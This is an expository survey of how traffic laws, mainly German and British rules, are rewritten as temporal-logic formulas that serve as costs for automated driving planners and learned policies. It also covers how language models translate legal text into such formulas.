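# Formalized traffic rules as temporal-logic costs for driving agents

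## Background: driving agents, traffic law and temporal logic

Automated vehicles have to obey traffic laws written for human drivers. A person can apply a phrase such as "safe distance" or "if necessary" without further instruction, but driving software works with positions, speeds and times, so an engineer first has to turn each phrase into a test on those numbers. For a little over a decade, researchers have done this by rewriting traffic rules as formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. A program can check a drive against such a formula and score how badly the drive breaks it. This score can serve as a cost, a number that the driving software is designed to keep low.

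A broken-down car that blocks the lane, where the only way past crosses a solid white line, shows most of the difficulties. In Britain, Rule 129 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* forbids a driver to cross double white lines when the nearer one is solid, but permits it "if necessary" to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. The government's guidance on *Road markings* limits the exception to a stationary vehicle "blocking the lane". A human driver will hardly notice the difference, but an engineer has to choose a wording, then decide how long a vehicle must stand still before it counts as stationary (a car waiting at a red light has stopped too) and how far away oncoming traffic must be before the road counts as clear.

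In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) work through nearly the same scene. The automated vehicle whose behaviour is at issue, known in the field as the ego vehicle, has three rules: never collide, eventually make progress, and always stay between the lane boundaries. The lane rule has no British-style exception, so crossing a boundary always breaks it. They compare five trajectories, which are sequences of states that a vehicle passes through or plans to pass through. Each rule gets a whole-number cost, which is 0 if the trajectory keeps the rule. The table lists the trajectories from best to worst.

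| Trajectory | What the ego vehicle does | Collision cost (0–1) | Progress cost (0–6) | Lane cost (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | Passes the car and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | Passes the car but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| e | Stays in its lane and makes little headway | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| d | Stays in its lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

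All three ways round the obstacle break the lane rule, so a yes-or-no verdict on that rule cannot distinguish a short excursion from one that never ends, but graded costs can. Because b leaves the lane and e makes almost no progress, choosing between them also requires ranking the rules, and the road itself does not determine that ranking. Halder and colleagues rank collision avoidance above progress and progress above lane keeping, so b is better. If progress and lane keeping are swapped, e is better on the same costs, and the vehicle waits behind the breakdown.

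Halder and colleagues reject an alternative to ranking, which is to write every exception into the rules beforehand, as Rule 129 does for stationary vehicles. They argue that too many combinations of rules may conflict to list them all. Waiting is not always possible either. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a vehicle that meets an obstacle too late to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. A ranking that puts avoiding collisions first allows the crossing without a written exception.

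### Planners, learned policies, costs and rewards

Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger (2020), in *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving*, divide the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing builds a model of the surroundings, planning software searches possible trajectories for the one with the lowest cost, and acting turns the plan into steering and motor commands. Many planners use separate layers to choose the route, the manoeuvre and the exact trajectory. A planner can treat traffic rules as hard limits or as costs. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe a planner that treats them as hard limits. It looks up the rules that apply and rejects every manoeuvre that breaks one, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. If a broken-down car blocks the lane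 in such a zone, the planner can only wait, unless its database also contains an exception for this case.

A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to an action or a trajectory. It does not need to search while driving. Some systems combine sensing, planning and even acting in a single network, which is called end-to-end driving. Halder and colleagues note that learned methods run fast but typically lack formal guarantees. Reordering the rules in a planner changes the next trajectory selected, but making the same change to a learned policy usually means retraining it.

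Both approaches optimize a number, either a cost or a reward. A cost is assigned to a trajectory, and lower is better; in driving it commonly combines travel time, energy use, discomfort and rule violations. A reward is assigned to what a learning system has just done, and higher is better, so a cost with its sign reversed can serve as a reward. The relative sizes of the terms affect which behaviour scores best. Suppose each metre of progress earns one point and each second outside the lane loses 20. Passing the broken-down car with five seconds outside the lane then loses 100 points, so it raises the total reward only if more than 100 metres of otherwise unreachable road lie ahead. With a penalty of 200 points per second, more than a kilometre of such road would be needed.

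Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The policy acts, the simulator returns a new situation and a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the engineer intended. If it counts distance alone, training will favour crossing solid lines wherever that saves time. Adding a large enough penalty for crossing can produce a vehicle that stays put. One response is constrained training, which sets a limit on rule-breaking instead of a penalty.

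### Traces, predicates and temporal operators

To check a drive, a program needs a trace, which is the recorded or predicted sequence of states of all road users, and predicates, which are tests on the state at one moment. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues define "in front of" by comparing the rear of one vehicle with the front bumper of the other, and "in the same lane" by checking whether the sets of lanes the two vehicles occupy overlap. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues convert the data that a vehicle's black box would hold, predicate by predicate, into rows of true and false values, and a temporal formula is a statement about those rows.

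Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines predicates with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators that refer to other steps of the trace. Five of them matter most for traffic rules:

- Globally (G): the condition holds now and at every later step. G(¬collision) means that the ego vehicle never collides.
- Eventually (F, for "future"): it holds now or at some later step. F(at-destination) means that the vehicle arrives.
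- Until (U): one condition holds at every step before a step at which another holds. "Slow down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement" becomes slowing U on-pavement.
- Once (O): the condition holds now or held at some earlier step. O(cut-in) means that another vehicle is cutting in or has done so before.
- Previously (P): it held at the step just before. P(green) means that the light was green a moment ago.

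F(φ) is short for "true until φ", and G(φ) is short for ¬F(¬φ), which means that φ does not fail at any later point. Once is defined similarly from "since", the past-time counterpart of until. An implication a → b is false only when a holds and b does not, so a rule about overtaking is satisfied whenever nobody overtakes. Operators can also be nested. Maierhofer and colleagues identify the start of a cut-in with cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in), which holds when the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not one step ago. Their safe-distance rule uses this to give the ego vehicle some time to restore the gap after a cut-in.

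Under Boolean semantics, a formula is evaluated once, at the first step of the trace, as either true or false. Suppose the software samples the pass around the broken-down car six times, and the predicate in-lane is true, true, false, false, true, true. Then G(in-lane) is false because in-lane is false at two steps. The trace does satisfy a more lenient rule, G(¬in-lane → F(in-lane)), which requires only that the vehicle return whenever it has left the lane. A trace that ends outside the lane, like that of trajectory a, violates this rule. So a different formula can separate a from b even without graded costs.

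Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but recordings are finite, so Rizaldi and colleagues and Maierhofer and colleagues both interpret their formulas over finite traces. G(φ) then requires φ only up to the last sample. If the recording stops while the pedestrian is still in the road, "slow down until she reaches the pavement" is false, however slowly the car was going. The problem is more serious for the lenient lane rule, which on a finite trace tests only the last step. A vehicle that spent a minute on the wrong side and returned just before the end would pass.

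### Why timed rules need MTL or STL

Time in linear temporal logic (LTL) is abstract, in that only the order of events counts, as Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues note in their review, *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*. This makes some traffic rules hard to express. German law, for example, requires an overtaking driver to return to the right lane as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote this in LTL as G(merging ↔ safe-to-return), which requires the vehicle to start merging at the exact moment it becomes safe. They tested the formula on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre by an existing controller, which satisfied their other overtaking rules but violated this one. They then weakened the formula to G(merging → safe-to-return), which the controller satisfied, but a vehicle that never merges back would satisfy it too. The rule needs a tolerance that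 allows the vehicle to merge within a set number of seconds after it becomes safe, and Rizaldi and colleagues suggest a timed logic for this.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches an interval to each temporal operator. With time in seconds, G(¬in-lane → F[0,10](in-lane)) requires the ego vehicle to return to its lane within ten seconds of leaving it. The Boolean reading stays the same, except that the operator applies only to steps inside the interval. LTL can express such intervals by counting steps. At ten samples a second, "within three seconds" means now or at one of the next thirty steps. However, this makes the formula long, and its meaning changes with the sampling rate.

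Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps MTL's time intervals and makes every predicate a numerical inequality over real-valued signals. A speed limit over a drive of length T becomes G[0,T](v(t) < v_max), where v(t) is the vehicle's speed at time t. The Highway Code recommends a two-second gap on fast roads and suggests measuring it against a fixed point such as a sign. MTL can express this almost word for word by requiring that, whenever the vehicle ahead passes the sign, the ego vehicle does not pass it during the next two seconds. STL would instead compare distance with speed and require d(t) − 2v(t) ≥ 0 at all times, where d(t) is the distance to the vehicle ahead. At 30 metres per second, the gap must be at least 60 metres. A gap of 55 metres gives −5, which means the driver is 5 metres short. Such a number for a whole formula is called its robustness.

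This helps explain why Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road. However, Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL specifications, although users of temporal logic often call it intuitive.

### A short history

Attempts to write law as logic are older than automated driving; Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986. An early attempt for traffic was Rizaldi and Althoff's 2015 paper, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, which formalized highway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty behind many national traffic codes. They used higher-order logic and the proof-checking program Isabelle, not temporal logic. Their motive was liability, as they argued that a vehicle that provably keeps the rules cannot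 be responsible for a collision. By 2017, Rizaldi and a larger group had formalized German overtaking law in LTL. In 2019, Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy introduced rulebooks, which rank rules for cases where they conflict. Fuller rule sets followed in 2020, when Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll covered dual carriageways in LTL in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, and Maierhofer and colleagues covered German motorways in MTL and checked their formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. In 2022, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, formalized German rules for junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to use such formulas in learned driving. A 2023 review by Mehdipour and colleagues lists neural networks that use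 STL rules to predict how nearby vehicles will move, and a small set of LTL rules with a numerical score for reinforcement learning. More recent work, which Manas and colleagues still class as experimental, uses the legal text directly. A retrieval program finds the traffic law that applies, and a language model interprets it and advises the planner, for instance to stop near a school bus with flashing lights.

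## How a traffic law becomes a formula

German law requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead but gives no number. Maierhofer and colleagues attribute this vagueness to courts having to decide cases even when they have little evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so it could apply an exact rule, but someone has to write that rule first. Their 2020 paper on German motorways divides this work into four steps: collect the legal sources, restate the rule in plain language, define predicates, and compose a formula in metric temporal logic (MTL).

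### The four steps

The statute alone is seldom enough to write a formula. To formalize motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, or StVO), the Vienna Convention, court decisions, advice from lawyers and a legal commentary (a reference book on how to interpret each paragraph of the law). They cite the commentary for six of the nine rules they print. Only the ban on reversing and U-turns is based on one paragraph of the StVO alone.

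The next step is to restate the law in plain language, including the situation in which the rule applies. One paragraph of law can produce several rules. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for example, covers both the distance to the vehicle ahead and braking without good reason, so it becomes two rules, R_G1 and R_G2 (the G stands for "general"). Lawyers can check a plain-language restatement against the law far more easily than they can check a formula.

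The third step turns the terms of that sentence into predicates, using positions, speeds and a map. The map consists of short road segments, each with a type (such as main carriageway or access ramp) and line markings. The predicates are modular, so the distance rule, the braking rule and the test for congestion all use "in the same lane". The last step joins the predicates with logical and temporal operators into a formula that matches the restated sentence.

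Much of the difficulty lies in defining the predicates. The formula for the speed rule, R_G3, only requires four of them to hold at all times: the ego vehicle must keep to the limit for its lane, the limit for its vehicle type, a speed at which it can stop within its field of view, and a speed from which it can slow down for a lower limit without braking abruptly. Even the field-of-view speed requires a small calculation. It is the highest speed from which the vehicle can brake to a standstill within its sensor range, which the paper sets at 200 metres, assuming the worst case in which the vehicle starts out accelerating at its maximum rate.

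### The safe-distance rule, R_G1

Under section 4(1), in the English translation that Esterle and colleagues use, a driver behind another vehicle must "as a rule" keep far enough back to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows or stops. The restatement by Maierhofer and colleagues adds a case that this sentence does not mention. If another vehicle cuts in and takes up the gap, the ego vehicle has a set time, counted from the start of the cut-in, to restore it. They set this time at three seconds. For the ego vehicle and one other vehicle o, the formula is:

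G( in-same-lane(ego, o) ∧ in-front-of(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut-in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut-in(o, ego)) ) → keeps-safe-distance(ego, o) )

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- cut-in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut-in(o, ego)) is true only at the step where a cut-in begins.
- O[0,3] makes this true if such a step occurred at any point in the last three seconds.
- ¬ reverses it, so the condition becomes that no cut-in by o has begun in the last three seconds.
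- The two position predicates limit the rule to a vehicle that is in the ego vehicle's lane and ahead of it.
- The arrow requires a safe distance whenever all of these conditions hold, and G applies the requirement at every step of the trace.

The program checks the formula separately for every other vehicle within sensor range. Suppose a car cuts in at second 10 and leaves a gap that is too short. Until second 13, the left side of the arrow is false, so the formula holds whatever the ego vehicle does, even if it drives closer. After those three seconds, the ego vehicle breaks the rule if the gap is still too short.

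The three seconds begin when the cut-in predicate becomes true, which requires that o occupy more than one lane, overlap the ego vehicle's lane and point towards it. This happens as soon as the first corner of the car crosses the line, so a slow lane change uses up part of the ego vehicle's allowance. A car ahead that drifts over the line and steers back also meets these conditions, so it counts as cutting in again and gives a tailgating ego vehicle another three seconds.

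### The distance formula

The predicate keeps-safe-distance compares the actual gap, from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the other vehicle's rear, with a minimum:

d = v_ego² / (2·a_ego) − v_o² / (2·a_o) + v_ego · t

Here v_ego and v_o are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, a_ego and a_o are their maximum decelerations, and t is the ego vehicle's reaction time. If the vehicle ahead brakes fully, it travels v_o²/(2·a_o) before it stops. The ego vehicle first covers v_ego · t at unchanged speed and then needs v_ego²/(2·a_ego) to stop. The gap must be at least the ego vehicle's total distance minus the distance the vehicle ahead travels.

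Comparing only the two stopping points could miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the vehicle in front can brake harder than the one behind, which rules this out. Once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so only the final gap needs checking.

They set the ego vehicle's braking at 10 m/s², the other vehicle's at 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the ego vehicle's braking distance is 900/20 = 45.00 metres, the other car's is 900/21 = 42.86 metres, and the reaction distance is 9.00 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 45.00 − 42.86 + 9.00 = 11.14 metres, which the ego vehicle covers in less than 0.4 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, which Esterle and colleagues chose for their own safe-distance predicate, the reaction distance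 rises to 30 metres and the minimum gap to 32.14 metres. At this speed, the Highway Code's two-second gap would be 60 metres.

Because the two braking values are almost equal, the braking distances nearly cancel and the reaction time accounts for most of the result. The assumed braking values also matter. If the ego vehicle could brake at only 8 m/s², the first term would be 56.25 metres and the minimum gap, at 0.3 seconds, would double to 22.39 metres. The MTL formula contains none of these numbers and is the same whether the required gap is 11 metres or 32.

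### Exceptions: driving faster than traffic on the left

Rule R_I2 (the I stands for "interstate") shows how a formula takes in a longer list of exceptions. German drivers may in general pass only on the left, so the restated rule forbids the ego vehicle to drive faster than any vehicle in a lane to its left. Maierhofer and colleagues found three exceptions in sections 7 and 7a of the StVO and the commentary. The formula has the shape

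G( left-of(o, ego) ∧ drives-faster(ego, o) → A ∨ B ∨ C )

with these three alternatives:

- A: the vehicle on the left is in a queue, in slow-moving traffic or in congestion, and the ego vehicle is only slightly faster.
- B: a broad line marking separates the two vehicles.
- C: the ego vehicle is on an access ramp and the other vehicle is on the main carriageway, but not in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion.

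Passing on the right is legal if at least one alternative is true, so another exception would add another "or". R_G1 instead puts the exception for cut-ins to the left of the arrow, with a "not" in front of it. For a condition a, a requirement c and an exception e, "if a and not e, then c" is logically equivalent to "if a, then c or e". Manas and Paschke use the "or" form for red lights in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*. Their basic rule requires a vehicle at a red light to stop before the line. The extended rule also allows a vehicle to cross the line while a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind it.

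The exceptions in R_I2 require their own predicates. A vehicle is "in congestion" if at least three vehicles ahead of it in the same lane are travelling at or below 2.78 metres per second (10 km/h). "Slow-moving traffic" and "vehicle queue" use the same count with limits of 30 and 60 km/h. A vehicle that meets either of the first two definitions is therefore also in a queue, so with these values the "or" in alternative A is equivalent to the queue test alone.

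If the left lane is moving at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) and the car beside the ego vehicle has at least three cars ahead of it, that car is in a queue. "Slightly faster" means by less than 5.55 metres per second, so the ego vehicle may pass at 16 metres per second but not at 18. The count of slow cars ahead ignores their distance and the vehicle's own speed. A fast car approaching a traffic jam is therefore "in congestion" as soon as the data include three slow cars anywhere ahead of it. The first three cars in the jam don't qualify, because each has fewer than three slow cars ahead.

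The table gives the main values that Maierhofer and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| What the number decides | Value |
|---|---|
| Time to restore the gap after a cut-in | 3 s |
| Reaction time | 0.3 s |
| Hardest braking, ego vehicle | 10 m/s² |
| Hardest braking, other vehicles | 10.5 m/s² |
| Abrupt braking | harder than 2 m/s² |
| Congestion | 3 vehicles ahead at 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) or less |
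| Slow-moving traffic | 3 vehicles ahead at 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) or less |
| Vehicle queue | 3 vehicles ahead at 16.67 m/s (60 km/h) or less |
| Slightly higher speed | less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
| Impeding traffic | 15 m/s (54 km/h) or more below the highest permitted speed |
| Suggested speed where there is no limit | 36.66 m/s (132 km/h) |
| Standstill | within 0.01 m/s of zero |
| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | 7 m |

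The paper labels these parameters "user-defined". The restated rules refer only to a "predefined time" or a "slightly higher speed", without giving numbers. A lawyer who approves the restated rules has therefore not yet approved the numbers, which could still be unfaithful to the law.

### Other routes from rule to model

Esterle and colleagues started from the same German statute in the same year but worked in LTL. They split each rule into a premise, which says when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which says what the driver must do. They put every exception in the premise with a "not" in front, then broke both parts down until a program could test each piece.

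Unlike R_I2, Esterle and colleagues' ban on passing on the right forbids a sequence in which the ego vehicle is behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it. A driver who draws level at a higher speed and then falls back breaks R_I2 but not this rule. Both rules make an exception for heavy traffic, but this one applies its exception when at least eight vehicles are within 20 metres, whatever their speed. It also exempts acceleration lanes altogether, while R_I2 allows only a slightly higher speed on the access ramp if the traffic beside it is queuing.

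Their formula also contains a slip that is easy to make when translating by hand. The premise is meant to exclude built-up areas unless the road is a motorway, but the printed version ends in "… ∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬built-up ∨ motorway", without brackets around the last two terms. Since "and" normally binds more tightly than "or", a program that read the formula literally would apply the ban on every motorway, even in dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues replayed recorded traffic to catch mistakes of this kind, reasoning that a rule that drivers seem to break almost all the time is probably wrong. The replays helped them find errors in their predicates.

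The legal analysis also found gaps in the law. The StVO requires a "substantially higher speed" for overtaking. The analysis found a court figure of 10 km/h for this, but only for trucks, and the formalized rule applies it to cars too. The analysis also found that the rule for merging in turn where a lane ends contradicts the right of way of traffic on the main carriageway, because the StVO does not make one an exception to the other.

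Rules for intersections need additional predicates. The 2022 paper on intersections by Maierhofer and colleagues defines predicates and functions that can be reused for other countries' rules. For example, a vehicle crosses a stop line if the line is in front of it at one time step and no longer in front of it at the next.

A formalization can also start from an engineering model instead of a statute. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), developed by the Intel company Mobileye, is a set of rules meant to describe safe driving and determine when an automated vehicle should not be blamed for an accident. The rules specify a safe distance and the proper response when a situation becomes dangerous. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) expresses them in STL and a related timed logic. Because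 RSS is already mathematical, this approach avoids most of the interpretation of legal language, but the resulting formulas match the law only as far as RSS does.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) uses the RSS distance to describe dangerous situations for testing. It covers 24 motorway scenarios from an international standard, such as a dangerous cut-in at a merge. Traffic rules mostly use "always", but these formulas rely on "eventually" and "until". A formula of the form "safe until dangerous" is true immediately if danger is present at the first step, so some early versions matched recordings that began with two cars too close together. Reimann and colleagues fixed this by requiring every scenario to begin with a period of safety.

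*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) turns British rules into timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of states with clocks and a condition on each move between states. In the automaton for Rule 170, on junctions, the vehicle starts away from the junction and then reaches it. It may check for a gap only if it foresees no collision and no pedestrian is ahead, and it may enter only if the gap is large enough. Otherwise it returns to the earlier state and checks again. A clock makes the check take time, because real vehicles need time to decide.

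This form suits rules that describe a procedure, and existing software can search a set of automata for conflicts, such as a red light combined with a green arrow that permits a turn. But the work is at an early stage. Alves and Schwammberger do not specify how large a safe gap is, because that depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. They also leave the vehicle's actions abstract, so their automaton for Rule 171, on stop signs, requires the vehicle to detect the sign and the line but does not yet model the stop.

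### Translation by language models

All of these projects relied on experts who had to know both the law and the logic. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) tested whether a large language model could write the formulas. The prompt contained two worked examples and lists of predicates and permitted operators, and it led the model through each translation step by step. The test set had 50 pairs of rules and formulas, mostly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention.

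GPT-4 translated 35 of 48 rules correctly (72.91%) with step-by-step reasoning and 21 (43.75%) without it. The total of 48 is inferred from the percentages and suggests that the two worked examples were excluded from the score. An older tool, nl2ltl, scored 29.16% on a simplified version of the task without time limits. GPT-4's formulas were always grammatical. Its most common mistake was a wrong logical connective, followed by a wrong predicate, such as stop_in_front(ego) where the list of predicates called for in_front(ego, stop).

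Connectives are hard to translate because everyday language uses them loosely. One rule in the test set applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", but the "and" has to become "or" in the formula, since no vehicle is at both. Only the GPT models got this right. The same rule requires the driver to give way to pedestrians and cyclists unless sign 205 indicates otherwise. In Germany, sign 205 is the give-way sign, so the reference formula cancels the duty to yield where the sign imposes one, and a model that matches the formula reproduces this error.

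People had also done part of the interpretation before the model received the text. The StVO requires a speed that leaves the driver in constant control, but Manas and colleagues replaced this with a speed below a maximum limit. They present TR2MTL as an assistant whose drafts an expert corrects.

Instead of prompting a model, *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on pairs of English sentences and STL formulas, then improved it by reinforcement learning. Four reward models scored its output on whether it contained the right basic conditions, whether it preserved the meaning, whether its length was close to the reference formula's, and how closely it matched that formula overall. On two test sets of 2,000 examples each, its formula accuracy was 68.38% and 59.85%, against 47.33% and 22.62% for GPT-4. The examples are general engineering requirements,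 not traffic law. Formula accuracy is measured symbol by symbol, so it can mark down a correct formula that is written differently from the reference.

Fang and colleagues counted 18 wrong numbers, 15 wrong operators, 14 redundancies and 6 errors in the basic conditions in 100 of the trained model's formulas. Their examples of such errors come from a simpler version of the model. One requirement calls for rear braking within two seconds if the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse. The model left out the reverse-gear condition, so the formula would make a car brake whenever another vehicle followed it closely. In another example, the model translated "remains below" with "eventually" instead of "always", so the condition would only have to hold at one moment.

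*ReasonSTL* (2026) combines external tools with rewards for intermediate steps. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses formulas drafted by language models to create test situations for automated vehicles.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) tests legal reasoning more closely. It uses 20 rules about solid white lines from German court decisions and keeps their legal phrasing. One rule forbids crossing the line even to identify an offender whose offence did no harm. GPT-4.1 translated the rules into Prolog, a logic programming language without temporal operators. It got 12 right when it had 19 examples to follow, and 15 when it had no examples but was told to identify who must do what, describe the scene and only then write the code.

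Describing the scene helps because the rules leave much unstated, for instance that a solid line can separate opposing traffic. No method captured the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become plain prohibitions, because Prolog has no "until". When a rule referred to a safe distance, the model often wrote a predicate with that name but did not define it. R_G1 needed a reaction time and two braking values to define this distance, and Zin and colleagues conclude that a language model cannot supply such values without outside data or a policy decision.

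A vehicle also has to identify which provisions apply where it is driving. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to match each one to a catalogue of 227 road and traffic features. Without further training, the model found 96% of the features that applied, but only 19% of the features it chose were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, it often added intersections and crosswalks that the text did not specify. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of the features it chose were correct, but it found only 39% of those that applied.

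Jian and colleagues got both figures high at once by training a short set of numerical cues for each feature. With these cues, the model found 95% of the features that applied, and 76% of the features it chose were correct. Their system then writes out what the vehicle must and must not do, in words rather than formulas. Its wording was compared with requirements that people derived by hand, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the untrained model scored 0.23 and 0.15.

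GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Qwen3-8B are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes with connectives and operators, but someone would still have to decide whether the reaction time in R_G1 is 0.3 seconds or 1 second.

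## What a formula leaves out of the law

Even a formula without mistakes can leave out part of the law. A program needs conditions it can test, but traffic law also contains standards such as "reasonable", unwritten exceptions, and room for police and courts to decide each case. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), the AI and law researcher Henry Prakken finds that most Dutch traffic rules are fairly precise, because drivers have to coordinate safely and efficiently. The rules are also few, change slowly and hardly ever depend on a driver's state of mind. Only a handful of provisions are truly open-ended, but one of them can override the detailed rules.

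### Open-ended standards

That provision is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or that might do so. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it creates an exception to any specific rule when following that rule would cause danger or obstruction. The detailed regulations also contain narrower open terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which Prakken takes to mean as far as is reasonable in the traffic, not as far as is physically possible. At a yellow light they must stop, unless they are too close for stopping to be reasonably possible.

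In their motorway rules, Maierhofer and colleagues define "impeding traffic" as driving at least 15 metres per second below the highest permitted speed. Prakken describes a case that shows what such a threshold can miss. Police in California stopped a Google self-driving car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Californian law forbids driving so slowly as to impede the "normal and reasonable" movement of traffic, unless safety requires it.

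The Google car was only 4.9 metres per second below the limit, so the motorway threshold would not have caught it. On a 35 mph road, that threshold catches only vehicles that have almost stopped. A town would need a different value, but no fixed speed difference accounts for the queue.

Prakken answers that a vehicle needs only a policy that complies with an open term, not the term's full meaning. He suggests that government and industry could agree on such policies as standards, perhaps drawing on the guidelines that insurers use to settle liability among themselves. This works well where the law sets a limit on only one side, because a cautious policy can then satisfy any reading a court might adopt. But the law limits speed on both sides, and the police stopped Google's car because of its cautious speed cap.

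### Thresholds that the law does not state

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague because courts lack evidence. If so, that reason for leaving out numbers doesn't apply to automated vehicles, which record their driving. They add that automated vehicles can comply strictly without disrupting traffic, because they react faster than people. Precise rules also help manufacturers, who want to avoid liability and can check compliance with such rules before a vehicle is on the road.

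The argument is convincing for distances, speeds and times. It is weaker for words such as "reasonable", because a better recording does not determine what they mean. A perfect recording of the Google car would show its speed and every vehicle in the queue, but someone would still have to decide whether safety required it to go that slowly.

Where a number is appropriate, the engineer often has to supply it. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) encode parts of the British Highway Code to train a driving model, and describe their equations as the framework's own "numerical interpretation" of the rules. For Rule 125, on adapting speed to conditions, they set separate speed thresholds for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and the vehicle must keep to the lowest.

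For Rule 126, on following distance, Dagda and colleagues multiply a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, which represent traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If a wet road doubles the distance and poor visibility multiplies it by 1.5, the formula requires twice the base distance when both apply, the same as on a wet road in clear air. Multiplying the two factors would require three times the base distance. The Highway Code gives no method for combining them, so the engineer has to choose whether to take the largest factor or the product, as well as choosing the numbers.

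Still, people can inspect and dispute a written threshold, such as the reaction time in the German safe-distance rule, much more easily than a human driver's idea of a safe gap.

### Unlisted exceptions and the purpose of a rule

German law forbids hard braking without good reason. In rule R_G2, Maierhofer and colleagues replace "good reason" with a closed list of acceptable cases:

- No vehicle is ahead, and the ego vehicle brakes gently.
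- There is an obstacle ahead, and the ego vehicle brakes only a little harder than it does.
- The gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than the safe distance.

The predicate for unnecessary braking considers only the ego vehicle and other vehicles, so a car that brakes hard for a deer on an empty motorway breaks the rule. An engineer could easily add animals to the predicate, but the next case might be a burst tyre or a fallen load.

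A ranking of rules, like the one Halder and colleagues use, avoids the need for a complete list of exceptions. If avoiding collisions, including those with animals, ranks above R_G2, the vehicle brakes for the deer and violates R_G2. But this works only if one of the ranked rules represents the reason for the exception. Prakken gives the example of a driver who carefully drives through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. Dutch law permits this under a general principle that a person may break a criminal provision when necessary to protect a legitimate interest. A planner whose rules cover only collisions, lanes and progress cannot represent that interest.

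An exception can also be too broad if the formula omits its purpose. The red-light formula by Manas and Paschke lets the ego vehicle cross the stop line while a priority vehicle is behind it. The exception is meant to let an ambulance through, but the formula does not require that crossing the line make room for it. The ego vehicle could cross even if the ambulance had a free lane beside it.

Dagda and colleagues turn a principle into a list. Rule H1 of the Highway Code gives the greatest responsibility for reducing danger to the road users who can do the most harm. Together with Rule H2, on priority for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, it becomes a check that requires the vehicle to slow down in three situations:

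- Pedestrians are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the vehicle is turning into or out of.
- Pedestrians are at a zebra crossing, or pedestrians or cyclists are at a parallel crossing.
- Pedestrians are at a light-controlled crossing, and the vehicle's signal is red.

None of the three rules covers a child who runs out between parked cars, although the principle plainly applies. Dagda and colleagues present the list as a selection, so a vehicle would need other rules to handle this case.

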